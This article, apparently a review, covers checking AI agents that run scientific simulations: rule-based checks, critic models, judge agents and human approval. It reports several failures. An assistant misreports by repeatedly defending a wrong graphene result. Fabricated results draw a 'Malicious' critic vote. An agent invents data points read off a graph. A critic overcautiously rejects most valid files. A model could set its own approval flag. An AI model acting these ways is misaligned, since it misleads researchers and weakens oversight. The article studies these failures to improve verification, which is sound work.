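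A close fit to a straight line can also give a wrong answer. The activation energy measures how strongly heat speeds up the growth, and it is calculated from how k changes with temperature. AutoMOOSE's growth rates at three temperatures fit a straight line almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.994. But the slope gave an activation energy of 0.296 electronvolts, 29% higher than the 0.23 the user had entered. The simulation written by a person gave 0.267. *AutoMOOSE* attributes most of the error to the small number of grains, and a set of 1,000 simulations, most with far more grains, gave 0.228. The error was visible only because the correct value was an input, so a user measuring an unknown activation energy could not have detected it from the fit.

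### Writing the rules

Some checks apply to many problems. Taverniers and colleagues use one set of physics checks for fluid flow, rock deformation and faults, and software selects the ones relevant to each problem. Fidelity checks have to be specific to each request, and new physics usually needs new rules. AutoMOOSE has tests for grain growth and alloy separation, but its modules for two other kinds of problem are still placeholders. In each case, an expert has to decide what to measure and how large an error to allow.

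Programmed checks can themselves be wrong. In the first supersonic-step run by Oza and colleagues, a check reported a fatal error and the agent stopped. The check searched the log for signs of an arithmetic error and matched a line that OpenFOAM prints at every start to show that detection of such errors is on. After Oza and colleagues corrected the check, the same run passed without being recomputed.

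Checks also catch only the kinds of error their writers anticipated. Taverniers and colleagues added the test of the injection schedule after the model had failed to follow the schedule. Oza and colleagues set their limit on the growth of the sideways forces after the cube simulation had already run. Each check will catch the same error next time, but a person had to notice it first.

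## Can a language model check the work?

A language model can read a whole input file and flag anything in it, including errors that nobody has written a rule for, so many pipelines use one as a reviewer alongside programmed checks. The usefulness of its review depends largely on what information it has that the file's author lacked.

An agent that rereads its own work gains no new information, because it has the same training, documents and conversation, including its own earlier explanations. A critic, a second model that reviews the agent's work, starts without that conversation and may be a stronger model, but it usually reads the same instructions and manual pages. A model that can run programmed tests also gets new information, such as how much the answer changes when the time step is halved.

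### An assistant that defended a wrong result

The graphene-reactor study in *False Summit and Silent Drift* shows how self-checking can fail. In the last stage, Claude Opus 4.6 had to calculate how fast graphene covers the copper foil. It wrote three faulty versions of the reaction code. The first didn't slow the growth as the foil became covered, and the third inverted the molar mass in the formula for gas density.

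With this code, graphene covered 98.5% of the copper within half a second. Chiang and He expected this to take about 200 times longer, based on published reaction rates. The coverage was also above 95%, the level at which growth and etching should balance.

When the researcher questioned the result, Claude defended it with the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which fresh gas arrives. Claude argued that this number was far below 1 and that the result was normal for such a reactor. When challenged a second time, Claude repeated the argument in more detail, and the third time it reframed the argument but reached the same conclusion. It had explained earlier results in the same way. Only a manual audit of the equations and the code revealed the errors.

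A low Damköhler number means that methane arrives much faster than the copper uses it up, so the methane level stays nearly uniform, but it doesn't determine how long the copper takes to fill. GPT gave the same explanation when as much methane left the tube in its model as entered it. The actual cause was a mistake in the density formula, which had almost stopped the reaction. Because the explanation fits both a reaction 200 times too fast and one that had almost stopped, it isn't evidence that either result is right. The researcher found GPT's mistake by running the model with an artificially thick piece of copper.

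The usual checks passed for reasons that had nothing to do with the growth rate. The solver converged because the wrong equations also have a solution. Coverage stayed between 0 and 100% because of how the code updates it. In its final form, Claude's code calculates the coverage θ after each time step Δt as

θ_new = θ_s + (θ_old − θ_s) e^(−rΔt)

where θ_s is the final coverage and r is the combined rate of growth and etching. This moves θ part of the way from its old value to θ_s. If both of those lie between 0 and 1, so does the new value, even if r is 200 times too large. The mass balance compares the methane that leaves the gas with the methane that the reaction consumes. Both follow from the same reaction rate, so they agree at any rate.

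A short calculation of the expected time would have exposed the error:

τ ≈ Γ/J

Here Γ is the number of growth sites per unit area and J is the rate at which the reaction fills them. Chiang and He put τ at roughly 100 seconds. The values in GPT's final model, 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ mol/m² and 7.13 × 10⁻⁸ mol/m² per second, give about 880 seconds. The estimates differ widely because nobody had calibrated the reaction rates, but half a second is much too short by either estimate. The recommended workflow now includes this calculation. If the copper fills more than ten times faster than τ, the user should audit the model and accept no explanation from the assistant.

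It's less clear which error caused the speed-up. One passage of the paper attributes it to the missing slowdown and another to the density formula. The missing slowdown is too weak to be the main cause, because it accounts for only a factor of about 4. Without it, and ignoring etching, coverage grows linearly and reaches 98.5% after about 1τ. With it, in its simplest form, coverage follows 1 − e^(−t/τ) and takes 4.2τ to reach the same level. Inverting the molar mass could have a much larger effect, but the paper's appendix reports that this error nearly stopped the reaction.

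One case can't show how often self-checking fails, but similar defences occurred in three of the study's four combinations of assistant and instructions. In each case, the assistant explained a result but had no independent value to compare it with.

### A committee of critics

Park and colleagues added a separate reviewer to Paimon, which they call a critic committee. It consists of two calls to GPT-5. Each receives the full record of a subtask, including the instruction, the agent's actions and the output of its tools, and casts one of four votes:

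- Pass: the agent followed the instruction and there is no visible error.
- Concern: something may be wrong, for example because the agent never inspected its output file.
- Reject: there is a definite error.
- Malicious: the agent recognises that it has failed and fabricates results to get past the checks.

The critics read LAMMPS scripts before the job starts, to avoid wasting computing time on a bad script. For other software, they review the subtask when the agent tries to finish it. The subtask fails if any critic votes Malicious. Otherwise, the work goes back with feedback if it gets one Reject vote or two Concern votes, and it passes if it gets only one Concern vote. The subtask also fails if the critics still object after the allowed rounds of revision.

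The committee raised the share of correct thermal-conductivity scripts from 72% to 95%, mainly by catching the missing "virial" keyword, without which LAMMPS counts the kinetic energy three times. On a harder task, depositing copper atoms on a surface, the share rose from 19% to 34%. It reached 64% when GPT-5.4 replaced all the models, including the one that wrote the scripts.

The critics also helped in the lithium-diffusion pipeline, where they reviewed the analysis of the results. Among runs that reached the last stage, the share with a wrong but plausible diffusion coefficient fell from 17.8% to 7.5%.

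In the "virial" case, the agent's record already contained the manual page, so the critics found the error without any new documents. A second reading can therefore help even when it adds no new information. But the critics ran on GPT-5, while the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote the scripts. Rejected scripts also got another attempt. The tests don't separate the benefit of a second reader from the benefits of a stronger model and more attempts.

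All 30 full simulations had the committee, and silent errors remained in 4 of them. In one, the orchestrator reported an unconverged diffusion coefficient without a warning. The committee could not catch this error because it reviews the subtasks but not the orchestrator's final report. In the other three, the critics missed errors of kinds that the staged tests check for.

The critics compare the work with the orchestrator's instruction for the subtask, so they can also miss errors made at the start of the pipeline. If the orchestrator misinterprets the user's request, an agent can follow the instruction perfectly and the critics are unlikely to flag a problem.

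### A critic that rejected almost everything

A reviewer has to approve good work as well as find errors. Taverniers and colleagues tested an optional critic for GEOS input files on both, using 12 pairs of files that they hadn't used in development. Each pair had one valid file and one that contradicted a single explicit requirement in the request. They chose contradictions that the programmed checks would miss. Before the test, they decided to include the critic in their main results only if it found at least 10 of the 12 contradictions and approved at least 11 of the 12 valid files.

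The critic found all 12 contradictions but approved only one of the 12 valid files and sent the other 11 to a person. It also proposed corrections to the defective files, and 7 of the 12 corrections passed the programmed checks. One of those 7 also changed an unrelated setting for how often GEOS saves statistics. Taverniers and colleagues left the critic out of their main results.

The critic had to identify the specific contradiction in each defective file, so it did more than object to everything. But it still wouldn't save people much work. If 10 of every 100 input files contained an error, then at the rates in this test the critic would flag all 10, along with about 82 of the 90 valid files. A person would have to examine about 92 files to find 10 errors. The test included only 12 valid files, so the true approval rate for valid files could be as high as 35%, but even then the critic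 would flag about 58 of the 90.

In the system that Park and colleagues built, the agent first tries to resolve each objection itself, so not every objection goes to a person. This saves human time, but if an objection is mistaken, the agent may change a correct script to address it.

### Do the author and the reviewer share blind spots?

The practical case for model reviewers is strong. A model can read every script without tiring, even when there are a thousand. Stopping one bad twelve-hour run can save more time than many reviews take. Model reviewers have also found real errors that the agents running the simulations missed.

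Adding more reviewers helps less if they all miss the same errors. Suppose each of two critics misses a share m of the errors, and c is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent critics to 1 for identical ones. The share that both miss is

m² + c·m(1 − m)

If two critics each miss 20% of errors, and do so independently, both will miss the same error 4% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 12%, and with a correlation of 1 the second critic adds nothing. Likewise, a reviewer that misunderstands a LAMMPS option in the same way as the author will approve the mistake.

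Tests outside simulation suggest that models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. This happened more often when the models had the same developer or base architecture, and when they were more accurate. A stronger model may therefore make fewer mistakes as a reviewer than a weaker one, but share a larger proportion of them with a strong model whose work it checks.

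Changing the type of reviewer may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well ordinary language models and decision models, which are cheaper and faster, grade work against written criteria. The language models made nearly all of the same errors that the main decision model made confidently, even when set to reason at length. A second decision model, from another company and built on a different base model, showed a similar pattern on six of seven sets of graded work. Passing cases from one judge to another brought only small gains.

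The study counts disagreement with human graders as an error, even though human graders sometimes disagree with each other. The judges may also have read the criteria more literally than people did. The data can't distinguish these explanations from shared training. Grading is different from checking a simulation, where a manual or a test run can often settle the question.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the GEOS input files and served as the critic, and it found every planted contradiction. So a model can find errors in the kind of files it writes, at least when the request states the requirement. But researchers chose those errors, so the test doesn't show whether the model would notice its own. A better test would measure how many of an agent's actual silent errors the critic finds. The basic LAMMPS agent's misuse of the "com" option, which happened almost every time, would be a good error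 to include.

### A judge with programmed tests

A reviewer that can calculate something depends less on a model's opinion. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes a pipeline with such a reviewer. A language model turns the request into a specification with six parts: the region to simulate, the equations, the boundary conditions, the starting state, the quantities wanted and the permitted error. Another agent writes and runs the solver. The Judge Agent checks the specification and the planned method before the run, and the result afterward.

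Before the run, the Judge checks that the units are consistent, that the problem has a single stable solution, and that the numerical method suits it. In a simulation of burning methane, for example, some reactions were about 10¹⁰ times faster than others. The Judge rejected a simple time-stepping method because it would have needed extremely small steps to follow the fastest reactions, and the pipeline chose a method suited to such problems. After the run, the Judge checks conservation laws, symmetry and physical limits. The pipeline can redesign a rejected plan up to three times.

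Yang tested the pipeline on 134 cases. Without the Judge, 56 of them (42%) gave wrong answers with no warning. Checks before the run reduced this to 8, and checks after the run reduced it to 2 (1.5%). The cases included 72 tasks from 12 outside scientists, and the success rate on those tasks rose from 53% to 89%.

At first sight, 1.5% seems hard to reconcile with 8 failures in 72 tasks. The full results explain most of the difference:

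| Outcome with the Judge | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Correct, no quality warning | 58 |
| Correct, with a quality warning | 6 |
| Rejected because the problem was ill-posed | 3 |
| Rejected because the request was ambiguous | 2 |
| Ran out of memory | 2 |
| Wrong answer | 1 |

Seven of the eight unsuccessful tasks produced no answer, so they couldn't mislead anyone. Rejecting the three ill-posed problems was also correct. The 1.5% rate includes only wrong answers given without a warning, across all 134 cases. The count is uncertain because the main text reports two such answers, but the supplement lists three that the final checks missed among the deliberately difficult inputs alone. Three would make the rate 2.2%.

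The mix of cases also affects these percentages. Yang used 12 of the 134 problems to design the checks, so success on those was expected. Another 50 were inputs written to make the pipeline fail, so 42% is a poor estimate of how often ordinary requests go wrong. The 72 outside tasks are better evidence because an independent coordinator collected them before the pipeline ran any. The 95% confidence interval for their success rate is 80% to 95%. Part of the improvement may still come from the redesigns, since the tasks that succeeded without a quality warning averaged 1.4 redesigns each.

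Yang, the paper's only author, founded the company that develops the pipeline and acknowledges this as a significant conflict of interest. Three outside researchers repeated the work, but only on the 12 development problems. The paper also lists the language model as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main text but as the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the supplement. An independent group would need to repeat the 72 tasks before anyone could rely on the headline figures.

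The supplement describes the Judge's tests as deterministic and independent of the language model. The results are therefore mostly evidence for programmed checks and show little about whether a model can judge a simulation by reading it. Automating the checks saves expert time. Yang estimates that doing them by hand would take a person two to four hours per problem, while the Judge added an average of 12% to the running time.

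Both silent failures in the main text occurred near a point where the solution can switch from one form to another. For example, a ruler squeezed from both ends stays straight until the load reaches a critical value, then bows to one side. Near that load, a tiny difference can change the answer completely, and the estimated error grows without limit. Yang proposes changing the inputs by 5% and warning the user if the answer changes by more than half, but hasn't yet built or tested this check.

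The pipeline's error bounds also depend on the specification, which a language model writes. Given 20 deliberately vague or incomplete requests, the model wrote the wrong equations for four of them. One passage says the Judge caught all four, and another says it catches 75%. The lower figure may count only the three that the pipeline corrected without human help.

The Judge caught these errors because the units were inconsistent or the values were impossible. The graphene reactor's inlet speed of 14.6 m/s was wrong, but its units were right, gas can move at that speed, and the equations still had a solution. If the specification included that speed, the Judge could certify an accurate solution to the wrong problem.

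## Which steps need a person, and what does that person need to check?

Checking every line of every simulation by hand would take most of the time an agent saves. A pipeline should therefore stop for human review only where the review is likely to prevent enough harm to justify the time it takes.

### A rule for placing a human check

The expected loss from one kind of error in one run is

L = p × m × D

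where p is the chance that the agent makes the error, m is the chance that the other checks miss it, and D is the damage if nobody finds it. A review can't save more than this, so it isn't worth doing if it costs more than L. Reviewers also miss things. If a reviewer finds a share r of the errors that reach them, a review with cost C pays for itself when

r × L > C

The table works through two kinds of error in a carbon dioxide storage simulation, with invented numbers.

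| | Wrong injection rate | Syntax error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent makes it (p) | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that other checks miss it (m) | 20% | 0.1% |
| Damage if nobody finds it (D) | 100 hours of work | 100 hours of work |
| Expected loss per run (L) | 60 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Time to review (C) | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |

The agent makes syntax errors eight times as often as it sets a wrong injection rate, but the solver rejects nearly all the syntax errors, so proofreading for them would waste the reviewer's time. Checking the injection rate takes 15 minutes and is worthwhile if the reviewer is careful. A reviewer who finds 80% of the wrong rates saves 48 minutes per run, but one who finds only 14% saves about 8.

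The damage an error does depends on what the result is for. If the result only helps someone choose the next simulation, and a mistake would waste 10 hours, the expected loss from a wrong injection rate falls to 6 minutes, which is less time than the check takes. Damage also grows as later steps build on an error, so it's better to check a liquid's density before a 12-hour run than after.

Real values for p and m are scarce. In the 30 full runs of Paimon, the battery-electrolyte agent, silent errors got past every check in 4 runs, so p × m for the whole pipeline was about 13%. If each error wasted 10 hours, the expected loss would be 80 minutes per run, and a half-hour review would have to find at least 38% of these errors to save as much time as it takes. With only 30 runs, the true expected loss could be anywhere from about 30 minutes to 3 hours per run.

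### What to check at each step

| Step | Typical error | What software can catch | What a person needs to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | Fixing the base of a cube that should be free to slide | Missing values and conflicts that developers anticipated | Does the specification describe the intended problem, including the agent's assumptions? |
| Choose the physics and data | Leaving the gas density out of a transport equation | Impossible values and known bad combinations | Is an important effect missing, and where did each key value come from? |
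| Write the input file | Giving one rock layer the permeability of another | Syntax, invalid names, and differences from an approved specification | Are the few values that control the answer right, if no program has compared them with the request? |
| Run and repair | Deleting part of the problem to clear an error | Crashes, unfinished runs and edits to the file | Did any repair change the physics? |
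| Process the output | Subtracting the ions' own motion from their diffusion | Outdated files and numbers that don't match the raw data | Do the formula and time window measure the requested quantity? |
| Write the report | Giving the baseline's result as the new method's | Numbers with no link to a result file | Does each main claim use the right number? |
| Accept the result | Trusting a precise but wrong answer | Broken conservation laws and poor convergence | Does the result agree with an independent estimate, and is the model good enough for the decision? |

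For most projects, the steps in the first two rows and the last row should have a checkpoint, where the pipeline waits for a person. Software can compare a file with a specification, but it can't check whether the specification matches what the user meant. For the steps in the middle rows, a person usually needs to check only what the software flags, plus an occasional sample. The exception is a new processing formula, which someone should check once before the agent applies it to hundreds of runs.

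### Where existing pipelines involve a person

AutoFLUKA, the 2024 agent for radiation simulations, stopped for a person to check the layout of the input file and again to judge the results. Checking the results makes sense because they can reveal an error from any earlier step. But this check comes after the run has used its computing time, and a wrong number often looks reasonable. The layout check was useful because FLUKA's input format is awkward, but software can now do most of it.

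Yarmohamadi's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support and Visualization for LLM-Assisted Structural Simulations*, instead places the human check before the run. The system connects GPT-4o to Code_Aster, a solver that calculates how structures bend under load. The user describes a beam in ordinary language, and the agent collects eight settings, including the beam's length, stiffness, cross-section and load. It then lists all eight and waits for approval. Each approval allows one run.

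The best argument for this design is that it stops the agent from silently filling in missing values. If the agent chose a missing stiffness itself, the engineer might believe that the simulation used their own material when it didn't. The agent in Yarmohamadi's thesis is allowed to use default values only if the engineer asks for them. In five test cases, it asked about missing and ambiguous values, and it refused to simulate a beam fixed at both ends because the system couldn't model one. However, the system handles only two simple kinds of beam, all the completed runs used the same kind, and Yarmohamadi ran and judged every test.

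Confirming every setting becomes harder as the list grows. Eight values fit on a screen, but the GEOS input format has nearly 3,000 attributes. Even with eight, confirming a complete request took six turns of conversation, while Yarmohamadi had expected two or three. People also overlook wrong values in short lists. The thesis's table for the fifth case lists loads of 1,500 and 2,500 newtons, but the runs used 15,000 and 25,000.

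The approval also has to be outside the model's control. In the thesis, the function that starts a run works only if its "confirm" argument is True. In ordinary tool calling, the model writes the arguments itself, so it could set "confirm" to True without asking anyone, though Yarmohamadi considers it impossible for the model to bypass this check. A button that only the engineer can press would be a stronger safeguard.

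*Agent-MD* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) involves people much less during the runs. The study simulated how five kinds of clay dry out as the humidity falls from 90% to 30% and then to 10%. A language model proposed which clays to compare and when to accept a result, and a researcher approved the plan. An ordinary program then ran the simulations in segments. After each segment, it checked whether the amount of water and the spacing of the clay sheets had settled, then continued, accepted the result or stopped for review.

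The program ran 120 segments and stopped for review once, because it applied a time-step limit meant for one humidity to a clay's running total. LAMMPS keeps counting time steps when one simulation continues from another, so the total of 60.1 million included 42.1 million steps from the previous humidity and 18.0 million at the new one. The simulation was fine, and the researchers corrected the count and continued from the same point.

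A person who approved every segment would have made 120 decisions, nearly all of them routine, which is a reason to stop only when something unusual happens. But a silent error may not look unusual. If the agent had entered the wrong vapour pressure, the clay would have settled at the wrong water content and the program would have accepted it. Repeated testing also adds risk. The slowest simulation went through 24 segments, so it had up to 24 chances to look settled by luck. Wang and colleagues didn't compare their system with continuous human review, so it's unclear whether a person would have found errors in the results the system accepted.

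Another approach is to limit what the agent can change. Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* for calibration, the process of adjusting a model's uncertain values until its output matches observations. Their model of anal cancer has ten such values, one for each of ten age groups, giving the yearly chance that a precancerous lesion disappears. The language model Qwen3.6 27B could only propose these numbers. An ordinary program checked each proposal, ran the simulation and returned the results, so a bad proposal could waste a run but not damage the code.

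The language model's search needed 16 runs of the simulation, compared with 110 for an advanced numerical method, and its typical error was about 27 times lower. The predicted cancer rates fitted the data closely, but the ten probabilities jumped up and down between neighbouring age groups, which makes no clinical sense. The jumps disappeared once the researchers added a rule that the probability must never rise with age. With that rule, the two methods were about equally accurate.

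This rule had to come from someone who knew how the disease behaves, because the limits on the agent couldn't have provided it. A reviewer who checked only the fit would have accepted the incoherent version. The same problem can arise without a language model, because many different sets of values can produce nearly the same curve.

In *Toward Automated Simulation Research Workflow through LLM Prompt Engineering Design* (Liu, Chai and Li, 2024), an agent followed a person's research plan for up to 20 cycles without human intervention. It studied the shapes of polymer chains, and the GPT-4o version made almost no mistakes. When a problem is this well understood and mistakes do little harm, stopping for approval mostly adds delay. But a new research question has no known answer to check the results against, and a mistake in the plan would affect every cycle.

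Later polymer agents have added some restrictions. *ToPolyAgent* (2025) has an interactive mode and an autonomous mode, and the autonomous mode works better when the initial request is more detailed. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Coarse-Grained Molecular Dynamics of Polymers* (2026) allows at most five retries at building a molecule and at most two revisions at each of two later reviews.

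To combine these approaches, a person could approve a one-page specification and then let the agent run unattended within fixed limits. Software would stop the agent when the rules don't determine what to do, and the person would test the result. The person would then have two planned reviews per project instead of one per action, with more time for each.

### When approval becomes a habit

A checkpoint helps only if the person examines what they approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads people to follow bad advice and to miss problems that the system didn't flag.

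Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent. The agent repeatedly asked for permission to run commands, and one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automatic classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. A human check adds little when the person is looking for the same errors that a good automatic check already catches.

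Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with its own classifier. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and spotting a dangerous command is different from spotting a wrong boundary condition. Experts may do better on their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used participants with no stake in the task. Among experts doing tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent.

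People also can't judge an action if the approval request doesn't explain it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review was a factor in 105. In 31 of these, the request gave too little information. For example, a request might show a command to run a Python script but not what the script would do. In 80, the user had switched off approval requests, often because there were so many. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

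One remedy, described in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), is for a person to approve a whole plan instead of each action. In Anthropic's usage data, people rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single commands. They may have read the plans more carefully, or the plans may have contained more to disagree with.

An approval request for a simulation should state the physical consequences, such as "Inject 2 kg/s for 1,460 days, 252,288 tonnes in total, then stop." The reviewer can compare that rate, duration and total with the original request, whereas "Submit job 4 to the cluster?" gives them nothing to check. The approval request should also list every value that the agent assumed or changed since the last approval.

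A research group can test whether its reviews work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting wrong proposals and blocking them before they can do harm. A simulation group could occasionally change a unit in a specification, then record how often reviewers notice before the run starts. That rate is a direct estimate of r, the share of errors that a review finds.

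### Set the test before seeing the result

The researcher who built the graphene-furnace model in *False Summit and Silent Drift* was a newcomer and couldn't judge results by experience. Each stage therefore ended with a numerical test that the researcher had set in advance, and the assistant's explanations never counted as evidence.

| Stage | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 300 K at both ends of the tube and 1,273 K in the heated zone |
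| Methane transport | No change in methane when nothing reacts |
| Gas flow | Speed at the centre is twice the inlet speed, to within 1% |
| Heat and flow together | The gas speeds up as much as its loss of density requires |
| Transport in the expanding gas | Mass balances to within 1%, and methane stays uniform without a reaction |
| Surface reaction | Coverage stays between 0 and 100%, methane flows balance to within 0.3%, and switching off the reaction restores the previous stage |

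Setting the test before seeing the result makes it harder to accept a wrong result just because someone offers a good reason for it. A time limit written down beforehand would have settled the argument over how fast the graphene should grow. *Trusting the Tool* summarises similar findings from earlier work on other kinds of AI advice, in which people were less likely to rely on AI uncritically when they had to decide for themselves before seeing its recommendation. A reviewer can likewise estimate the answer before opening the result file.

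The wrong inlet speed still passed the third gate, because that gate tests only a ratio, and the overly fast growth passed the last gate, because that one has no condition on time. Each gate should therefore include at least one absolute quantity, such as a speed, time or mass, that someone has calculated without using the agent's output.

Chiang and He have since added tests for both errors and made the methane test more precise. With the reaction off, methane may now vary by at most 0.01% between the ends of the tube. They say their test for false methane loss would have caught that error in every version of the study. This is probably true, but they designed the revised gates after finding the errors, so only a new project can show how well the gates catch unfamiliar errors.

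An AI critic's comments may be more useful if the person reads them after finishing their own check. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code using AI-written reviews. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI reviews drew their attention to the points the AI raised.

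### When the published model is wrong

An agent can follow its source exactly and still produce a wrong simulation. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Idaho National Laboratory. The team works on TMAP8, a MOOSE-based program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel, moves through materials.

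One task was to reproduce a published model of tritium escaping from a heated ceramic. Radiation leaves defects in the ceramic that trap tritium, and heating repairs the defects and releases the tritium. Claude Opus 4.6 left out the term for this repair because the published paper hadn't stated it properly. Without it, the simulated ceramic held too much tritium and didn't respond to defect repair.

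A person found the error through extensive testing and what Bhave and colleagues call "adversarial human review", in which the reviewer looks for ways the model could be wrong. Automated checks alone didn't find it, and comparing the input file with the paper would have shown no difference. In this case, a reviewer could ask what should happen if the defects healed faster, then change that rate and see whether the simulation releases more tritium.

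This should happen before calibration. Bhave and colleagues later adjusted the model's parameters to fit the measurements, which reduced its error from 23.1% to 9.2%. If the repair term had still been missing, the fitting might have shifted the other parameters to compensate. The curve could then have matched the measurements well even though the parameters meant little, as happened with the cancer probabilities.

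In a second task, the agent had to read measurements off a published graph. It ignored some points and invented others without expressing any doubt, and the researchers eventually did the work by hand. A reviewer can quickly check the extracted points by plotting them over the original graph.

The laboratory's quality rules require an independent human reviewer, who may not be replaced by an AI. The person who directs the agent counts as the author, even if the agent writes all the code, so someone else has to do the review. This keeps a named person responsible and brings in someone who can question the source as well as the code.

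AI reviewers may be better than people at some parts of a review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared human and AI reviews of published papers, and several noted that the AI reviewers had examined the code more thoroughly. Software and language models can therefore do much of the line-by-line reading, while the human reviewer checks whether the source, the equations and the purpose make sense.

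Agents also increase the amount of material to review. Bhave and colleagues estimate that a task of this kind took about six hours with an agent, compared with four or five days for an experienced contributor without one, though the comparison wasn't controlled. The agents also tended to make the models more complicated than necessary, so it helps to have them simplify their work before a person reads it. The reviewer should then check the files directly, because the AI-written summaries of the sessions sometimes obscured how the agent made its decisions.

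### Who reviews the work of a novice?

Researchers who use AI coding tools mostly check the results themselves. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts from a 2025 survey of scientists who write code. Researchers described running the code in 52.8% of the accounts, but mentioned automated tests in only 3% and a review by another person in 2%. Respondents may have left out some checks, but the differences are large.

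Their confidence was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It depended more on how much they trusted the tool and themselves. Less experienced programmers rated the tool's ability above their own, so a novice who feels sure about a simulation may just be trusting the agent.

Novices can still do useful checks if they are careful and have a clear procedure. They can compare the settings with the request, convert units by hand, halve the time step, or switch off a reaction and see whether its effects disappear. In the graphene study, the novice started 12 major corrections with each assistant when working without instructions from the literature.

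Noticing that an equation lacks an important effect is much harder, because the reviewer has to know that the effect exists. The novice could compare the code term by term with published equations, but that works only if the novice finds the right source and the source is complete, which it wasn't in the tritium case.

The practical solution is for an expert to write the tests and the novice to carry them out. For a furnace like this one, the expert would list the effects the model must include, give a range for the main quantities, and say which results should prompt a call for help. The same list would work for many runs. For an important result, the expert should also review the specification and the final answer. If no expert is available, the novice can first have the agent solve a similar problem with a known answer, but should still treat the new result as provisional.

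### More checking for more serious decisions

Engineering standards already require more checking when an error could do more damage. NQA-1, a quality standard for the nuclear industry, sets strict requirements for software that affects safety and few or none for software that doesn't. ASME V&V 40 covers simulations of medical devices, and NASA-STD-7009 is NASA's standard for models and simulations. In both, the amount of checking depends on how much a decision relies on the simulation and how serious a wrong decision would be. A simulation that supports a laboratory test therefore needs less evidence than one that replaces the test.

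The same approach suits agents. For an exploratory run, programmed checks and a rough estimate of the answer may be enough. For a published result, a person should also approve the specification, and someone should recalculate the main number from the raw output. When safety depends on the result, the reviewer should be someone who didn't direct the agent, and the simulation needs to agree with measurements from a similar system.

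In the PHITS tests, two runs designed a radiation shield 3 cm too thin. In a training exercise, this error would waste a few minutes. If people are going to work behind the shield, a radiation specialist should list every source of dose and calculate the thickness separately before anyone builds it.
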